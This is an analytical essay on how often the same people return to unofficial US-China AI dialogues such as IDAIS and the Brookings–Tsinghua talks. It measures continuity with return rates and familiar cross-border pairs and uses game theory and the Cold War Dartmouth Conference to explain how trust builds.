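# Continuity of Core Participants in Unofficial AI Dialogues

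## What unofficial AI dialogues are and who attends them

Unofficial AI dialogues are private meetings where scientists, scholars, former officials and company staff from rival countries, especially the United States and China, discuss the risks and governance of artificial intelligence. The participants speak for themselves, not for their governments. Most of these meetings belong to a series and are held months apart. For each one, the organisers divide a limited number of seats between people who attended the previous meeting and newcomers.

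A round is one meeting in a continuing series that keeps at least one of its organisers throughout, though partners sometimes drop out. The core group is the participants who attend most rounds, and it is usually smaller than the pool of people the series draws on. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing runs an AI dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In Brookings' webinar about that dialogue, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), CISS deputy director Xiao Qian described a pool of nearly 30 experts on the Chinese side, some of whom could not come to every round but contributed in other ways.

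### Official, mixed and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks into tracks by who attends. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials attend in a private capacity alongside people from outside government. Track 2 talks are between people who do not represent their governments. The United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* makes the same distinctions.

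AI is now discussed on all three tracks. The American and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a standing China-US AI Dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A Track 1.5 series with AI on its agenda met in Beijing in August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported that Chinese agencies and think tanks met there with American participants, including the Asia Society. On Track 2, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI counts 12 AI dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

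People use these labels loosely. In their practitioner handbook *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, Burgess and Burgess (2010) point out that some people in the field classify talks by their purpose, regardless of who conducts them. "Track 1.5" can also mean private intermediaries whom officials have authorised to act for them. Some series called Track 2 admit serving officials as long as they speak only for themselves, but on a strict reading those series are Track 1.5.

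### Deniable ideas, and no power to commit

A government can disown a compromise that a professor suggests at a Track 2 meeting, whereas an official who suggests one in formal talks has made something close to an offer. R. David Edelman of MIT, a former US official and a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, made this argument in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference. Participants can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability", and the governments can later take up some of the results or none. Edelman said unofficial talks are also useful because people in government do not have time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies.

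Sarah Beran, who was the top China official at the National Security Council under President Biden, described one such use in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Direct talks between the two militaries had stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. American officials used Track 2 meetings to try out ideas on how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. They then returned to formal channels, and the two presidents agreed in 2023 to restart the military dialogue. The example is not about AI, and Beran is about to head an organisation that runs Track 2 talks. But she saw this from inside the government, so her account carries more weight than an organiser's claim of influence would.

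Participants in unofficial dialogues cannot bind anyone to what they recommend. In October 2025, a group of Americans and Chinese ended a round in Beijing by recommending, among much else, that the two countries agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) contains the recommendation but, despite its title, bound neither government. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in a Track 2 dialogue on economics, told NPR that such talks can buy time and lay groundwork but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Kyle Chan of Brookings told an audience in Washington that an official dialogue matters because it shows that Beijing has approved the conversation, China Daily reported.

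If the participants cannot decide anything, their influence depends on transfer, the passage of ideas or information from an unofficial dialogue into government decisions. Some transfer happens in writing, as when the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese partner send joint recommendations to agencies in both governments. Much of it happens in conversation. The American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials before a Track 2 round on military AI in Thailand in May 2024 and intended to meet them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*.

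### The AI series and their predecessors

Three series of unofficial AI dialogues have enough of a public record to study. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security began in October 2019. Brookings and CISS organise it with private money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains. Its participants are specialists in technology and national security, several of them former senior officials or retired officers.

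Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, as the organiser. Most participants are leading AI researchers from China and the West, and some are governance experts.

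The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, started its digital economy dialogue with the Guanchao Cyber Forum, a Chinese body, in Washington in March 2019. Participants include academics, think-tank experts, business people and, more recently, former officials. The agenda covers semiconductors, data rules and telecommunications as well as AI, so a regular participant may be a trade or insurance specialist rather than an AI researcher.

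All three series are young, so evidence on what happens to a group over decades has to come from older series on other subjects. The Pugwash Conferences began in July 1957, when the philanthropist Cyrus Eaton hosted 22 scientists from ten countries in a Nova Scotia fishing village to discuss nuclear weapons. Since then, according to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, an international secretariat has organised the meetings of people from science and public affairs. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents IDAIS as a similar exchange for a new technology.

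The Dartmouth Conference, between Americans and Soviet citizens, began in 1960. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *US-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960), the magazine editor Norman Cousins arranged the first meeting, the Ford Foundation paid for it, and Dartmouth College supplied the rooms. The Kettering Foundation later took over the administration. The participants were a broader mix than at Pugwash. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the Record* lists prominent citizens, academics, government officials and business leaders.

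Ten research institutes from around the Pacific founded the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) in June 1993 to create a standing forum on regional security, with a committee in each member country. *The Kuala Lumpur Statement* (1993) called for these committees to include government officials in their private capacities, so CSCAP is one of the dialogue series that fall between Track 2 and Track 1.5.

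### Two views of the returning participant

Supporters of a stable core argue that people talk frankly to those they know, and that a group can get further if it does not have to start again each time. The Pugwash organisation's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, credits its meetings with a combination of "candor, continuity, and flexibility" that official talks seldom achieve. USIP likewise lists the ability to build trust within the same group over years as one of the strengths of Track 2.

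Chris Meserole, who helped launch the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, expanded on this argument in the Brookings webinar. He said the personal relationships formed over dinners and side conversations at the early rounds were a great advantage when the pandemic forced the group online. The gain in substance is easiest to see at IDAIS. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes how the third IDAIS meeting, in Venice in September 2024, worked on enforcing the limits on AI development that the previous meeting, in Beijing, had proposed. A group of newcomers would have had to debate those limits first.

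The opposing view is that the same people keep having the same conversation and that nobody in power is listening any longer. Burgess and Burgess describe participants who burn out after saying the same things to the same people many times without seeing anything change. They are writing about conflict zones where many outside mediators recruit the same few locals for rival programmes, unlike a single well-run series that meets once or twice a year. But 12 AI dialogues drawing on a limited supply of American and Chinese specialists could begin to resemble those conflict zones. Xiao Qian, for example, attends both the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the National Committee's.

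A former senior US official who took part in the Thailand round told DefenseScoop that good Track 2 dialogues often connect to government through former officials, who can "go talk to our old colleagues" and debrief them over a beer. Those colleagues retire, move or lose their posts when an administration changes. Unless participants make new contacts, each departure leaves them with fewer people in government to brief, even if the dialogue itself is going well.

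Both views can be true of the same person. Someone in a tenth round may speak more freely with the other side than ever before but have fewer people at home to report to. Organisers need to know which of these changes faster, and whether anything can slow the loss of contacts at home. The source of the evidence also matters, because most of the public testimony in favour of returning members comes from those members. People whom the organisers dropped, or who stopped coming because they were bored, seldom appear on panels about the dialogue's achievements.

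### Persons, institutions and organisers

"Continuity" can mean that the same individuals attend, that the same institutions send people, or that the same bodies organize the meetings and invite the participants. A series of dialogues can have one kind of continuity without another.

Meserole worked at Brookings when the dialogue with Tsinghua began. He later moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, but kept attending, and by January 2025 he said he had taken part in 11 rounds. Brookings, by contrast, kept the leadership of the American side, but the person in that role changed. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, wrote *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020) as leaders of the first three rounds. Allen still gave the American welcome at the fifth round (Tsinghua CISS,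 *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V*, 2021). By 2025 Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, had led the delegation for a couple of years.

Organisers change as well. The National Committee has run every round of the digital economy dialogue, but its Chinese partner has changed from the Guanchao Cyber Forum to the China Institute for Innovation and Development Strategy and, since 2022, to the China-U.S. Green Fund. The Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, started inside FAR.AI, a research organisation, and left in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. All four founding scientists still attended the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in 2026.

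The rules of some series determine which kind of continuity they have. Pugwash invites each person by name, and its participants never claim to represent a country, as Scientific Russia explains. CSCAP's charter puts membership "on an institutional basis", so a national committee can replace everyone it sends and remain the same member. The Dartmouth Conference outlasted nearly all of its founders. In Russian Peace and Democracy's 1994 *Alla Bobroshova interview*, Bobroshova, who had known Cousins, said that only three people from the first group were still alive. She also recalled that the meetings stopped between 1964 and 1969 because of the Vietnam War. When the United States Institute of Peace launched Voorhees's *Dialogue Sustained*, it still called Dartmouth the longest continuous dialogue between American and Soviet or Russian citizens, a description that fits the series rather than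 its membership.

These differences matter because individuals, institutes and organisers each hold different things that people hope to preserve. Trust built over dinner is between two people, and a successor from the same institute does not inherit it. A working relationship with a ministry may belong to the institute, while the organiser has the files, the budget and the invitation list.

They also affect any attempt to measure continuity. Five Americans are on both the October 2025 list and the first-round list attached to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2019). Three of them had changed employers by 2025: Dennis Blair, who leads the delegation, and the China technology analysts Paul Triolo and Graham Webster. Comparing the two lists by institution would miss all three.

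## Counting who comes back in AI dialogues

Comparing the attendance lists of two meetings shows who came back, but the degree of continuity depends on how it is measured. A dialogue can keep most of its members from one meeting to the next and still seat most of them across from people they have not met. It helps to distinguish three measures: the return rate, the returnee share and the share of familiar cross-border pairs.

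### The three measures

The return rate, r, is the share of one round's participants who also take part in the next. If 20 people attend a round and 12 of them attend the next, r is 0.6.

The returnee share is the share of a round's participants who have attended any earlier round. If 12 of a round's 25 participants have attended before, its returnee share is 48%. When a group grows, newcomers can bring the returnee share well below the return rate. Someone who skips a round and then reappears counts towards the returnee share but not the return rate.

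Neither figure reflects which side participants are on. That matters a good deal in a dialogue between rivals, because two Americans could have come to trust each other without it. The share of familiar cross-border pairs does reflect this. A cross-border pair is one participant from each side, and the share is the number of pairs who have met in an earlier round divided by the total number of pairs. With thirteen participants on one side and twelve on the other, the total is 156.

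If each side sends n people to every round and both sides have a return rate of r, the pair share is r². On each side, rn people attended the previous round, so r²n² of the n² pairs across the two sides met then. With ten people a side and a return rate of 0.8, 64 of the 100 pairs met last time, so replacing a fifth of the people replaces more than a third of the pairs.

If the two sides have different return rates, or the group changes size, the share of familiar pairs is the fraction of one side's current members who attended last time, multiplied by the same fraction for the other side. Even if all the Chinese participants are returnees, only half of the pairs are familiar if only half of the Americans attended last time.

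Losses compound over several rounds. If every participant has the same chance r of attending the next round, regardless of how long they have been coming, and nobody returns after an absence, then a share r of the first-round members remains after one further round, r² after two, and rᵏ after k.

| Return rate | Pairs who met in the previous round | First-round members left after 3 further rounds | After 5 | After 10 | Rounds until half have gone |
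|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 36% | 22% | 8% | 1% | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 6.6 |

Even with a return rate of 80%, a series that meets twice a year loses half of its original members in a little over eighteen months. At 90%, the same loss takes more than three years. Small differences in the return rate matter a lot in the long run, yet in a group of 20 or 30, one or two people can change the rate by several points.

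### Who signed at IDAIS

The scientists' series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), has the best public record for this purpose because its participants sign a statement at each round. FAR.AI's IDAIS page has tags beside each name showing which rounds that person signed. The tags cover the first three rounds, but only Fu Ying has one for Shanghai in 2025. The full Shanghai list of 32 names is in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

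The table below combines the two. IDAIS is not strictly a two-country dialogue, so "mainland" means people at institutions in mainland China and "other" means everyone else. "Other" therefore includes both a Singaporean official and a Chinese doctoral student in Zurich.

| Round | Signatories (mainland / other) | Return rate from the previous round | Returnee share | Familiar cross-border pairs |
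|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 20 (4 / 16) | – | – | – |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 25 (13 / 12) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 25 (48%) | 32 of 156 (21%) |
| Venice, September 2024 | 33 (12 / 21) | 18 of 25 (72%) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 84 of 252 (33%) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 (15 / 17) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 21 of 32 (66%) | 87 of 255 (34%) |

Tsinghua University names only the four founders among the signatories at the 2026 London round. The founders have therefore signed at all five rounds, but four names are not enough to calculate a return rate.

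In none of these rounds had more than about a third of the cross-border pairs signed together before, which is lower than most people would guess from a series whose best-known participants never change. The share was especially low at Beijing, at 21%, because the mainland side grew from four people to 13. All four mainland participants who signed at Oxford signed again, as did half of the other 16 signatories, but the nine mainland newcomers formed 108 new pairs with the 12 people from elsewhere. The r² formula, which assumes constant size, would have given 36%.

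By Shanghai the total had settled down, and the formula does much better. A return rate of 58% implies that 33% of pairs had met at the previous round, and the actual share was 31%. (The 34% in the table also includes pairs who had last met at Oxford or Beijing.)

Most newcomers seem to come from the side hosting the meeting. Nine of the 13 new signatories at Beijing were from mainland institutions, as were eight of the 11 at Shanghai. At Venice, ten of the 14 were from outside the mainland. This is probably because local people are easier to invite and the local co-host has its own contacts. Alternating the meeting between the two sides has a considerable effect on the pair count, because many of the host side's participants change while the other side's stay much the same. At Shanghai, 14 of the 17 participants from outside the mainland had signed before, compared with only seven of the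 15 from inside it.

### A core that departs more slowly

Across the four rounds, 58 people signed, 29 of them only once. Sixteen signed at least three times, and this core group accounts for 55 of the 110 signatures. Seven people signed all four statements: the founding scientists, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum.

The random-departure model does not fit this pattern very well. Multiplying the three return rates gives a prediction of about five of the 20 Oxford signatories remaining by Shanghai. There were nine, including Max Tegmark of MIT and the Zurich student, Chen Xin, who had both come back after missing at least one round.

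The clearest departure from randomness came between Beijing and Venice. Of the 12 people who had signed at both Oxford and Beijing, 11 signed again at Venice, compared with seven of the 13 who were new at Beijing. The gap was narrower between Venice and Shanghai, where 12 of 19 returnees and seven of 14 newcomers signed again, and with such small numbers it could be due to chance. In both comparisons, though, returnees were more likely than newcomers to sign again, as one would expect if the group had a stable core and a changing fringe. A single return rate for the whole group averages over the two, so it overstates how quickly the core loses members and understates how quickly the fringe does.

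Some of the fringe participants come from companies. Four mainland signatories at the Beijing round were from business: the heads of the AI companies Zhipu and RealAI, the head of research at ByteDance, and the investor Edward Tian. None of them signed at Venice, although RealAI's Tian Tian returned for Shanghai. Zhipu was represented at Venice by its chief scientist, Tang Jie, instead of its chief executive, Zhang Peng. Counting institutions would show continuity here, even though the other side was meeting Tang for the first time.

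The return rates depend partly on whether organisers' staff are counted. Eleven people signed all of the first three statements, but three of them worked for the organisers: Gleave, Heide, and Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum. Two more Safe AI Forum researchers signed at Venice and Shanghai. Staff return because it is their job, so their attendance doesn't show that scientists think the meeting is worth another three days. Excluding staff reduces continuity only slightly, with return rates falling to 53%, 68% and 54%, and familiar pairs to 17%, 31% and 31%.

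A return rate also doesn't account for the time between meetings. The Beijing meeting took place less than five months after Oxford, while Shanghai came more than ten months after Venice. The return rates were similar, at 60% and 58%, but the first represents much faster turnover per year. If jobs and governments change over time, comparisons between series should allow for how often each meets.

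### Signatures are not attendance

This count uses signatures as an imperfect measure of attendance. Tsinghua AIR, the university's Institute for AI Industry Research, reported that more than 20 scientists and governance experts attended the Oxford round and that only some of them signed. Anyone who attended twice but signed only the first time, perhaps because an employer objected, appears in the table to have left.

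Counting signatures can also overstate who attended in person. Fu Ying, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the brain-inspired AI researcher Zeng Yi all signed at Beijing and again at Venice, but they joined the Venice discussion remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). If the measure is meant to capture people who have spent time together in person, these three should be removed from the Venice count, which lowers the share of familiar pairs from 33% to 28%.

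The signatures also omit some people who were present. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai round that his laboratory co-hosted, but his name is not among the 32. In both Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company executives. The officials are not on the lists, though they may be the people whose return matters most for a dialogue that hopes to influence governments. If the same scientists came every year but met a different vice minister each time, a return rate based on signatures would not show the change.

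The lists of signatories disagree. For Oxford, Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 names and omits McGurk, whom FAR.AI's page includes. The roster with the full Shanghai list has 19 names for Oxford, 24 for Beijing and 31 for Venice, compared with 20, 25 and 33 on FAR.AI's page. McGurk is again the missing name for Oxford and Beijing. For Venice, the missing names are Dawn Song of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin. Zhang's omission is probably a mistake and cannot mean that he stayed away, because Tsinghua AIR reported that he was in Venice and published his photograph.

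These discrepancies are small, but they affect the return rates noticeably because the groups are small too. On the shorter lists, the return rate from Beijing to Venice is 15 of 24, or 63%, instead of 72%. The rise and fall in the IDAIS return rate is therefore not much of a trend. Whichever list is used, somewhat more than half of each round's signatories sign again in the next round, and a much smaller share of the cross-border pairs have met before.

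### The digital economy delegations

The National Committee's digital economy dialogue avoids part of this difficulty, because the organisers publish delegations and not just signatures. The October 2025 list, in the agreement from the eighth round, has 16 Chinese and eight American members, as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations records. (The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes the participants in the series as evenly divided between the countries, so either the balance has shifted or the description is a loose one.)

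The five Americans who were also on the first-round list had stayed, or come back, over seven intervals. If the American delegation also had eight members in 2019, keeping five of them corresponds to a return rate of about 94% a round. If it had 16, the rate is about 85%. Both rates are well above any at IDAIS, and they cover more than six years, including a pandemic and two changes of US president.

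One of the delegates, Stephen Orlins, is the National Committee's own president, so the staff problem arises here too. Comparing the first and eighth lists also doesn't show whether a delegate came every time or missed four rounds in the middle. The delegate lists from Suzhou in December 2023, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, and from Washington in October 2024 would show this for the most recent rounds.

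The American figure may not hold for the Chinese delegation. The Chinese side has changed its organising body twice since 2019, and a new organiser usually has its own list of people to invite. Since the pair share is the product of the two sides' figures, it will be low if few Chinese participants return, even if most of the Americans do.

With 16 Chinese delegates and eight Americans, there are 128 cross-delegation pairs, and each American belongs to 16 of them. Replacing one American with a newcomer can therefore break up as many as 16 pairs who know each other, while replacing one Chinese delegate can break up at most eight. Each departure from the smaller delegation can disrupt continuity more, which bears on how organisers should rotate people.

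### The same people in several series

The counts so far treat each series separately, but many participants also meet elsewhere. Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side in the early Brookings–Tsinghua rounds, later signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. She counts as a newcomer at IDAIS in March 2024, although by then she had been discussing AI with Americans for more than four years.

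Institutes also link the series, even where no individual sits in all of them. Fu directs CISS at Tsinghua. Her deputy, Xiao Qian, attends both bilateral dialogues and is also vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. That institute's director, Xue Lan, signs statements at IDAIS, and its vice president, Liang Zheng, was in the October 2025 delegation with Xiao. The two offices therefore have people in all three series, who can presumably tell one another what they heard.

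The overlap extends to larger scientific meetings. In May 2026, Singapore hosted an exchange on AI safety research that led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). It was broader than the dialogues, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. All contributed as individuals, including staff of several governments' AI safety institutes. Seventeen of the contributors had signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements.

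Eight of the 17 IDAIS signatories sit on the 14-member steering committee, including all four IDAIS founders. The other nine are among the more than 90 ordinary contributors, or about one in ten. Two more committee members also took part in the dialogues: Chris Meserole, a veteran of the Brookings–Tsinghua series, and Zhou Bowen, who attended IDAIS in Shanghai but did not sign. So ten of the 14 people steering the Singapore document had taken part in unofficial AI dialogues. The overlap is much greater among those who set the agenda than among contributors as a whole, most of whom have no visible connection with IDAIS.

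Because of this overlap, the pair shares above are minimums. Gleave and Lu Chaochao, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both signed at Venice in September 2024 and at Shanghai in July 2025. In between, both were on the 111-entry participant list of the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI, 2025). They had probably met twice before Shanghai, but the IDAIS figures count only one earlier meeting. Other pairs with no earlier IDAIS meeting in common may have known each other for years.

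It also means that the number of dialogues is a poor guide to the number of people in them. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the digital economy delegates recommended in October 2025 that governments and organisers preserve and increase the current level of Track 2 talks and consider spinning off a separate discussion of commercial AI. If the new series recruits from the existing ones, its first round could have a recorded return rate of zero even though nearly all the participants already know each other.

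## How repeated meetings between the same people build trust

Two people from rival countries who have just met will usually tell each other only things that would do little harm if they got out. One of them might admit that colleagues at home disagree about how to interpret a new export rule. Over the several months before they meet again, the speaker learns whether the remark has turned up in a newspaper or a ministry's talking points. If it has, the speaker says less next time. If it hasn't, the speaker can risk sharing something more embarrassing, such as a private doubt about the government's published position.

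Most of this test takes place between meetings, so a longer meeting can't replace a second one. Passing it also earns trust only for the person who passed. In a plenary session, someone who trusts 11 of the 12 other people can still say only what they would tell the twelfth. One newcomer can therefore make everybody more careful, at least until dinner, when people choose whom they sit with.

Participants can report home without betraying each other's trust, because both sides know that these dialogues exist partly to inform governments. They object to seeing their names attached to a remark, or hearing a tentative idea come back as their country's official offer. Pugwash and the Dartmouth Conference both had rules against attribution. Such rules give some protection to the first disclosures, when participants don't yet have a record by which to judge each other.

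### When keeping a confidence pays

Game theorists model this kind of choice as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of two participants either keeps the other's confidence or exploits it. If both keep it, each gets R, the reward. If both exploit it, each gets P, the punishment. If only one exploits the other, the exploiter gets T, the temptation, and the other gets S, the sucker's payoff. Since T is larger than R, and P is larger than S, exploiting is the better choice in a single meeting whatever the other person does.

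In a series, the partner can respond. Suppose that each person keeps faith until the other breaks it, and never does so again afterwards. Let w be the weight on the future, meaning what a payoff in the next round is worth as a fraction of the same payoff now. Someone who always keeps faith collects R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). Someone who exploits the partner today gets T once and P in every later round, or T + wP/(1 − w). Keeping faith is at least as good when

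w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the textbook values T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

Turnover matters because a partner can respond only if both people come back. Suppose participants would give the next round a weight of 0.9 if they were certain to meet again. If each returns independently with probability r, the chance that both return is r², and the effective weight is 0.9r². Cooperation fails at a return rate of 60%, where the effective weight is 0.32, but holds at 80%, where it is 0.58. The break-even rate is about 75%.

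All three return rates for the scientists' series, IDAIS, are below the break-even rate, at 58% to 72%. The American side of the National Committee's digital economy dialogue is above it, at 85% or more. If one delegation returns at 90%, the other needs only about 62%, so a stable side can partly make up for a changing one. But nobody has measured the payoffs in this model, and the break-even rate depends heavily on them. Lowering T from 5 to 4, for example, reduces it to 61%. The model therefore shows why a moderate fall in the return rate could do disproportionate damage, but organisers can't use it to set a target rate.

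It also leaves out reputation within the group. If a participant leaks what a counterpart said, the other nine people on the counterpart's side will probably hear about it. The leaker then faces consequences on returning, even if the injured person doesn't return. Unless the group is very small, someone who remembers will almost certainly be there, so the effective weight rises from 0.9r² to nearly 0.9r. If the other side can hold an institute responsible for the people it sends, and the institute always returns, the weight goes back to 0.9 even if every individual changes.

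| Return rate | Only the injured partner responds | The whole group responds | The institution answers for its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Only the first two entries in the second column fail to meet the threshold of 0.5. Members of a dialogue with high turnover can therefore still keep confidences if they talk to one another and their institutions care about their own reputations. The last column is probably too optimistic, because an institute has to find out what its former delegate did and care enough to act, and the delegate has to care what the institute thinks.

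Leaks are also hard to trace, whereas in the model the victim always notices a betrayal and knows who is to blame. If only the injured partner responds, cooperation at a return rate of 0.8 requires about three in four betrayals to be discovered. When 25 people heard a remark, the person who leaked it may never be identified. This is one reason people save more sensitive information for a walk with one other person.

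The sucker's payoff S doesn't appear in the condition because the model assumes that both people already know each other's payoffs. Real participants don't, so they start with minor disclosures, which limit the loss if they have misjudged the other side. A patient opponent could still keep minor confidences for years in order to hear a major one. Cooperation is also at risk if everyone knows which round will be the last, as when a grant pays for exactly three meetings, because nobody can respond afterward to what happens in that round.

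### The Dartmouth Conference

The longest test of whether repeated meetings build trust is the Dartmouth Conference between Americans and Soviet citizens. Its third round, at Andover in Massachusetts, coincided with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992*, an interview by the sociologist Metta Spencer, Saunders said that the experience cemented bonds among the people there. Saunders, who had earlier helped draft the Camp David accords, was not there himself and joined only in 1981. Any bonds formed at Andover did not prevent the conference's long break during the Vietnam War.

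A recognisable core formed after that. The Kettering Foundation took charge on the American side, and on the Soviet side Georgy Arbatov's new institute for the study of the United States and Canada joined the Soviet Peace Committee as host. Arbatov kept coming until the end of the Cold War, as did Vitaly Zhurkin, who had started in about 1970. The Wilson Center's *The U.S.-Russia Relationship* lists the American organiser, political scientist Philip Stewart, as executive director from 1972 to 1990 and as co-moderator again from 2000.

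George Sherry, a United Nations official who interpreted at the meetings and took part in them, described the selection of members as "sort of self-chosen" in Russian Peace and Democracy's *George Sherry (Dartmouth Group), 1992*. Kettering's leaders and some senior participants decided together whom to invite. Sherry also recalled that Brent Scowcroft attended regularly while out of office and stopped when he became national security adviser.

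The full conference met only every 18 to 24 months, its participants varied, and its agenda followed the news. In 1981 participants asked what had happened to détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s. They blamed the arms race and the superpowers' involvement in regional wars, and set up a small task force on each. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, and Arbatov led the arms control task force, which met 15 times in ten years. Saunders and Yevgeny Primakov, a Middle East specialist who later became Russia's prime minister, led the regional conflicts task force, which had six or seven American members and met every six months. Its membership changed less than the main conference's.

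If trust builds as it does in a repeated game, the task forces' shorter interval between meetings should have helped as much as their stable membership. If people give a meeting six months away a weight of 0.9, they give one two years away about 0.66. If two participants each have an independent 0.8 chance of returning in either format, the chance that both return is 0.64, and the effective weight is 0.42 for the full conference and 0.58 for a task force.

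Saunders told Spencer how the regional task force worked. Nobody read papers; each side opened a subject with a statement of up to ten minutes, and after that nobody spoke for more than four or five. Primakov's rule was that "we will start the next meeting where this one left off", so the group did not go back over old complaints. Every subject also had a second purpose. When members discussed Afghanistan, which they added to the agenda in November 1986, they were also trying to learn why the two superpowers could not cooperate there.

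Saunders gave one example of regular participants changing their minds about the other side's politics. In 1981 the Soviet members refused to believe that the invasion of Afghanistan had killed the SALT II arms treaty in the US Senate. They thought President Carter had wanted to drop the treaty and had used the invasion as an excuse. By 1983 or 1984 the same people, including Zhurkin and Arbatov, accepted that American voters' distrust had made ratification impossible. The change took two or three years of hearing the same explanation from people they had come to know.

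Larger disclosures followed in the arms control group. In 1986, three years after the group first met, Arbatov, who had been a member of the Soviet delegation to the Reykjavik summit, made copies of the arms control proposals the delegation had put forward there. This fits the pattern of participants confiding more over time, but Moscow may simply have wanted influential Americans to see the proposals, in which case it is evidence of policy rather than trust.

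### Sustained dialogue

After about ten years of these meetings, Saunders turned the task force's habits into a method called sustained dialogue. Saunders (2001), in *The Virtue of Sustained Dialogue Among Civilizations*, distinguishes it from brief one-off exchanges, which people also call dialogue. A foreign colleague, asked what the word "dialogue" suggested in the colleague's own language, had answered "nice talk without a purpose or a destination". In sustained dialogue the same people meet repeatedly, and the agenda accumulates. The process has five stages:

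1. Opponents decide whether to meet at all.
2. They pour out their grievances, until someone names a problem that the whole group cares about.
3. They examine that problem and settle on a direction.
4. They work out what stands in the way, who could remove it and in what order.
5. They pass the plan to people outside the room who can carry it out.

The second stage can take a long time. In March 1993, three Americans and three Russians from the task force began using the method with opposing factions in Tajikistan's civil war, before the government and opposition had any other channel. The Tajiks needed three meetings of three days each to air their grievances. The stage ended when a participant said the real subject should be how to start negotiations on getting refugees home. A group that replaced half its members at each meeting would probably have kept returning to grievances, since newcomers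 arrive with their own. The Tajik dialogue was due to hold its 30th meeting in March 2001.

The Dartmouth task force continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, though the main conference did not meet between 1990 and 2014. When official contacts broke down over Ukraine in 2014, the Kettering Foundation asked Saunders and the Russian co-chairman, Vitaly Naumkin, to revive the conference, and a full session met in Ohio that November. They could arrange it within months because a small group had kept in touch. The Sustained Dialogue Institute's *International Work* gives a total of 142 three-day discussions by mid-2015.

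### Records and recollections

It is well documented that the meetings were frequent and that some participants served for a long time, but the effect is harder to establish. Saunders argued that nearly everyone who developed the "new political thinking" of 1985 to 1988, which changed Soviet foreign policy, had been through Dartmouth or a similar dialogue. When asked for Dartmouth's most important product, Arbatov named the people whose minds had changed. But the Soviet authorities decided who could attend, and they may well have sent scholars who were already curious about the West. In that case, many of the reformers would have been participants even if the meetings had changed nobody. Saunders conceded to Spencer that it is very hard to show that a dialogue made a difference at a particular moment.

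Participants' memories also conflict. Saunders said that Primakov last attended in May or June 1988 and could not return after joining Gorbachev's circle. Sherry remembered him attending while on Gorbachev's Presidential Council, which was created in 1990. Since two insiders disagree about whether the best-known Soviet member was still attending, their recollections of who persuaded whom need checking against documents.

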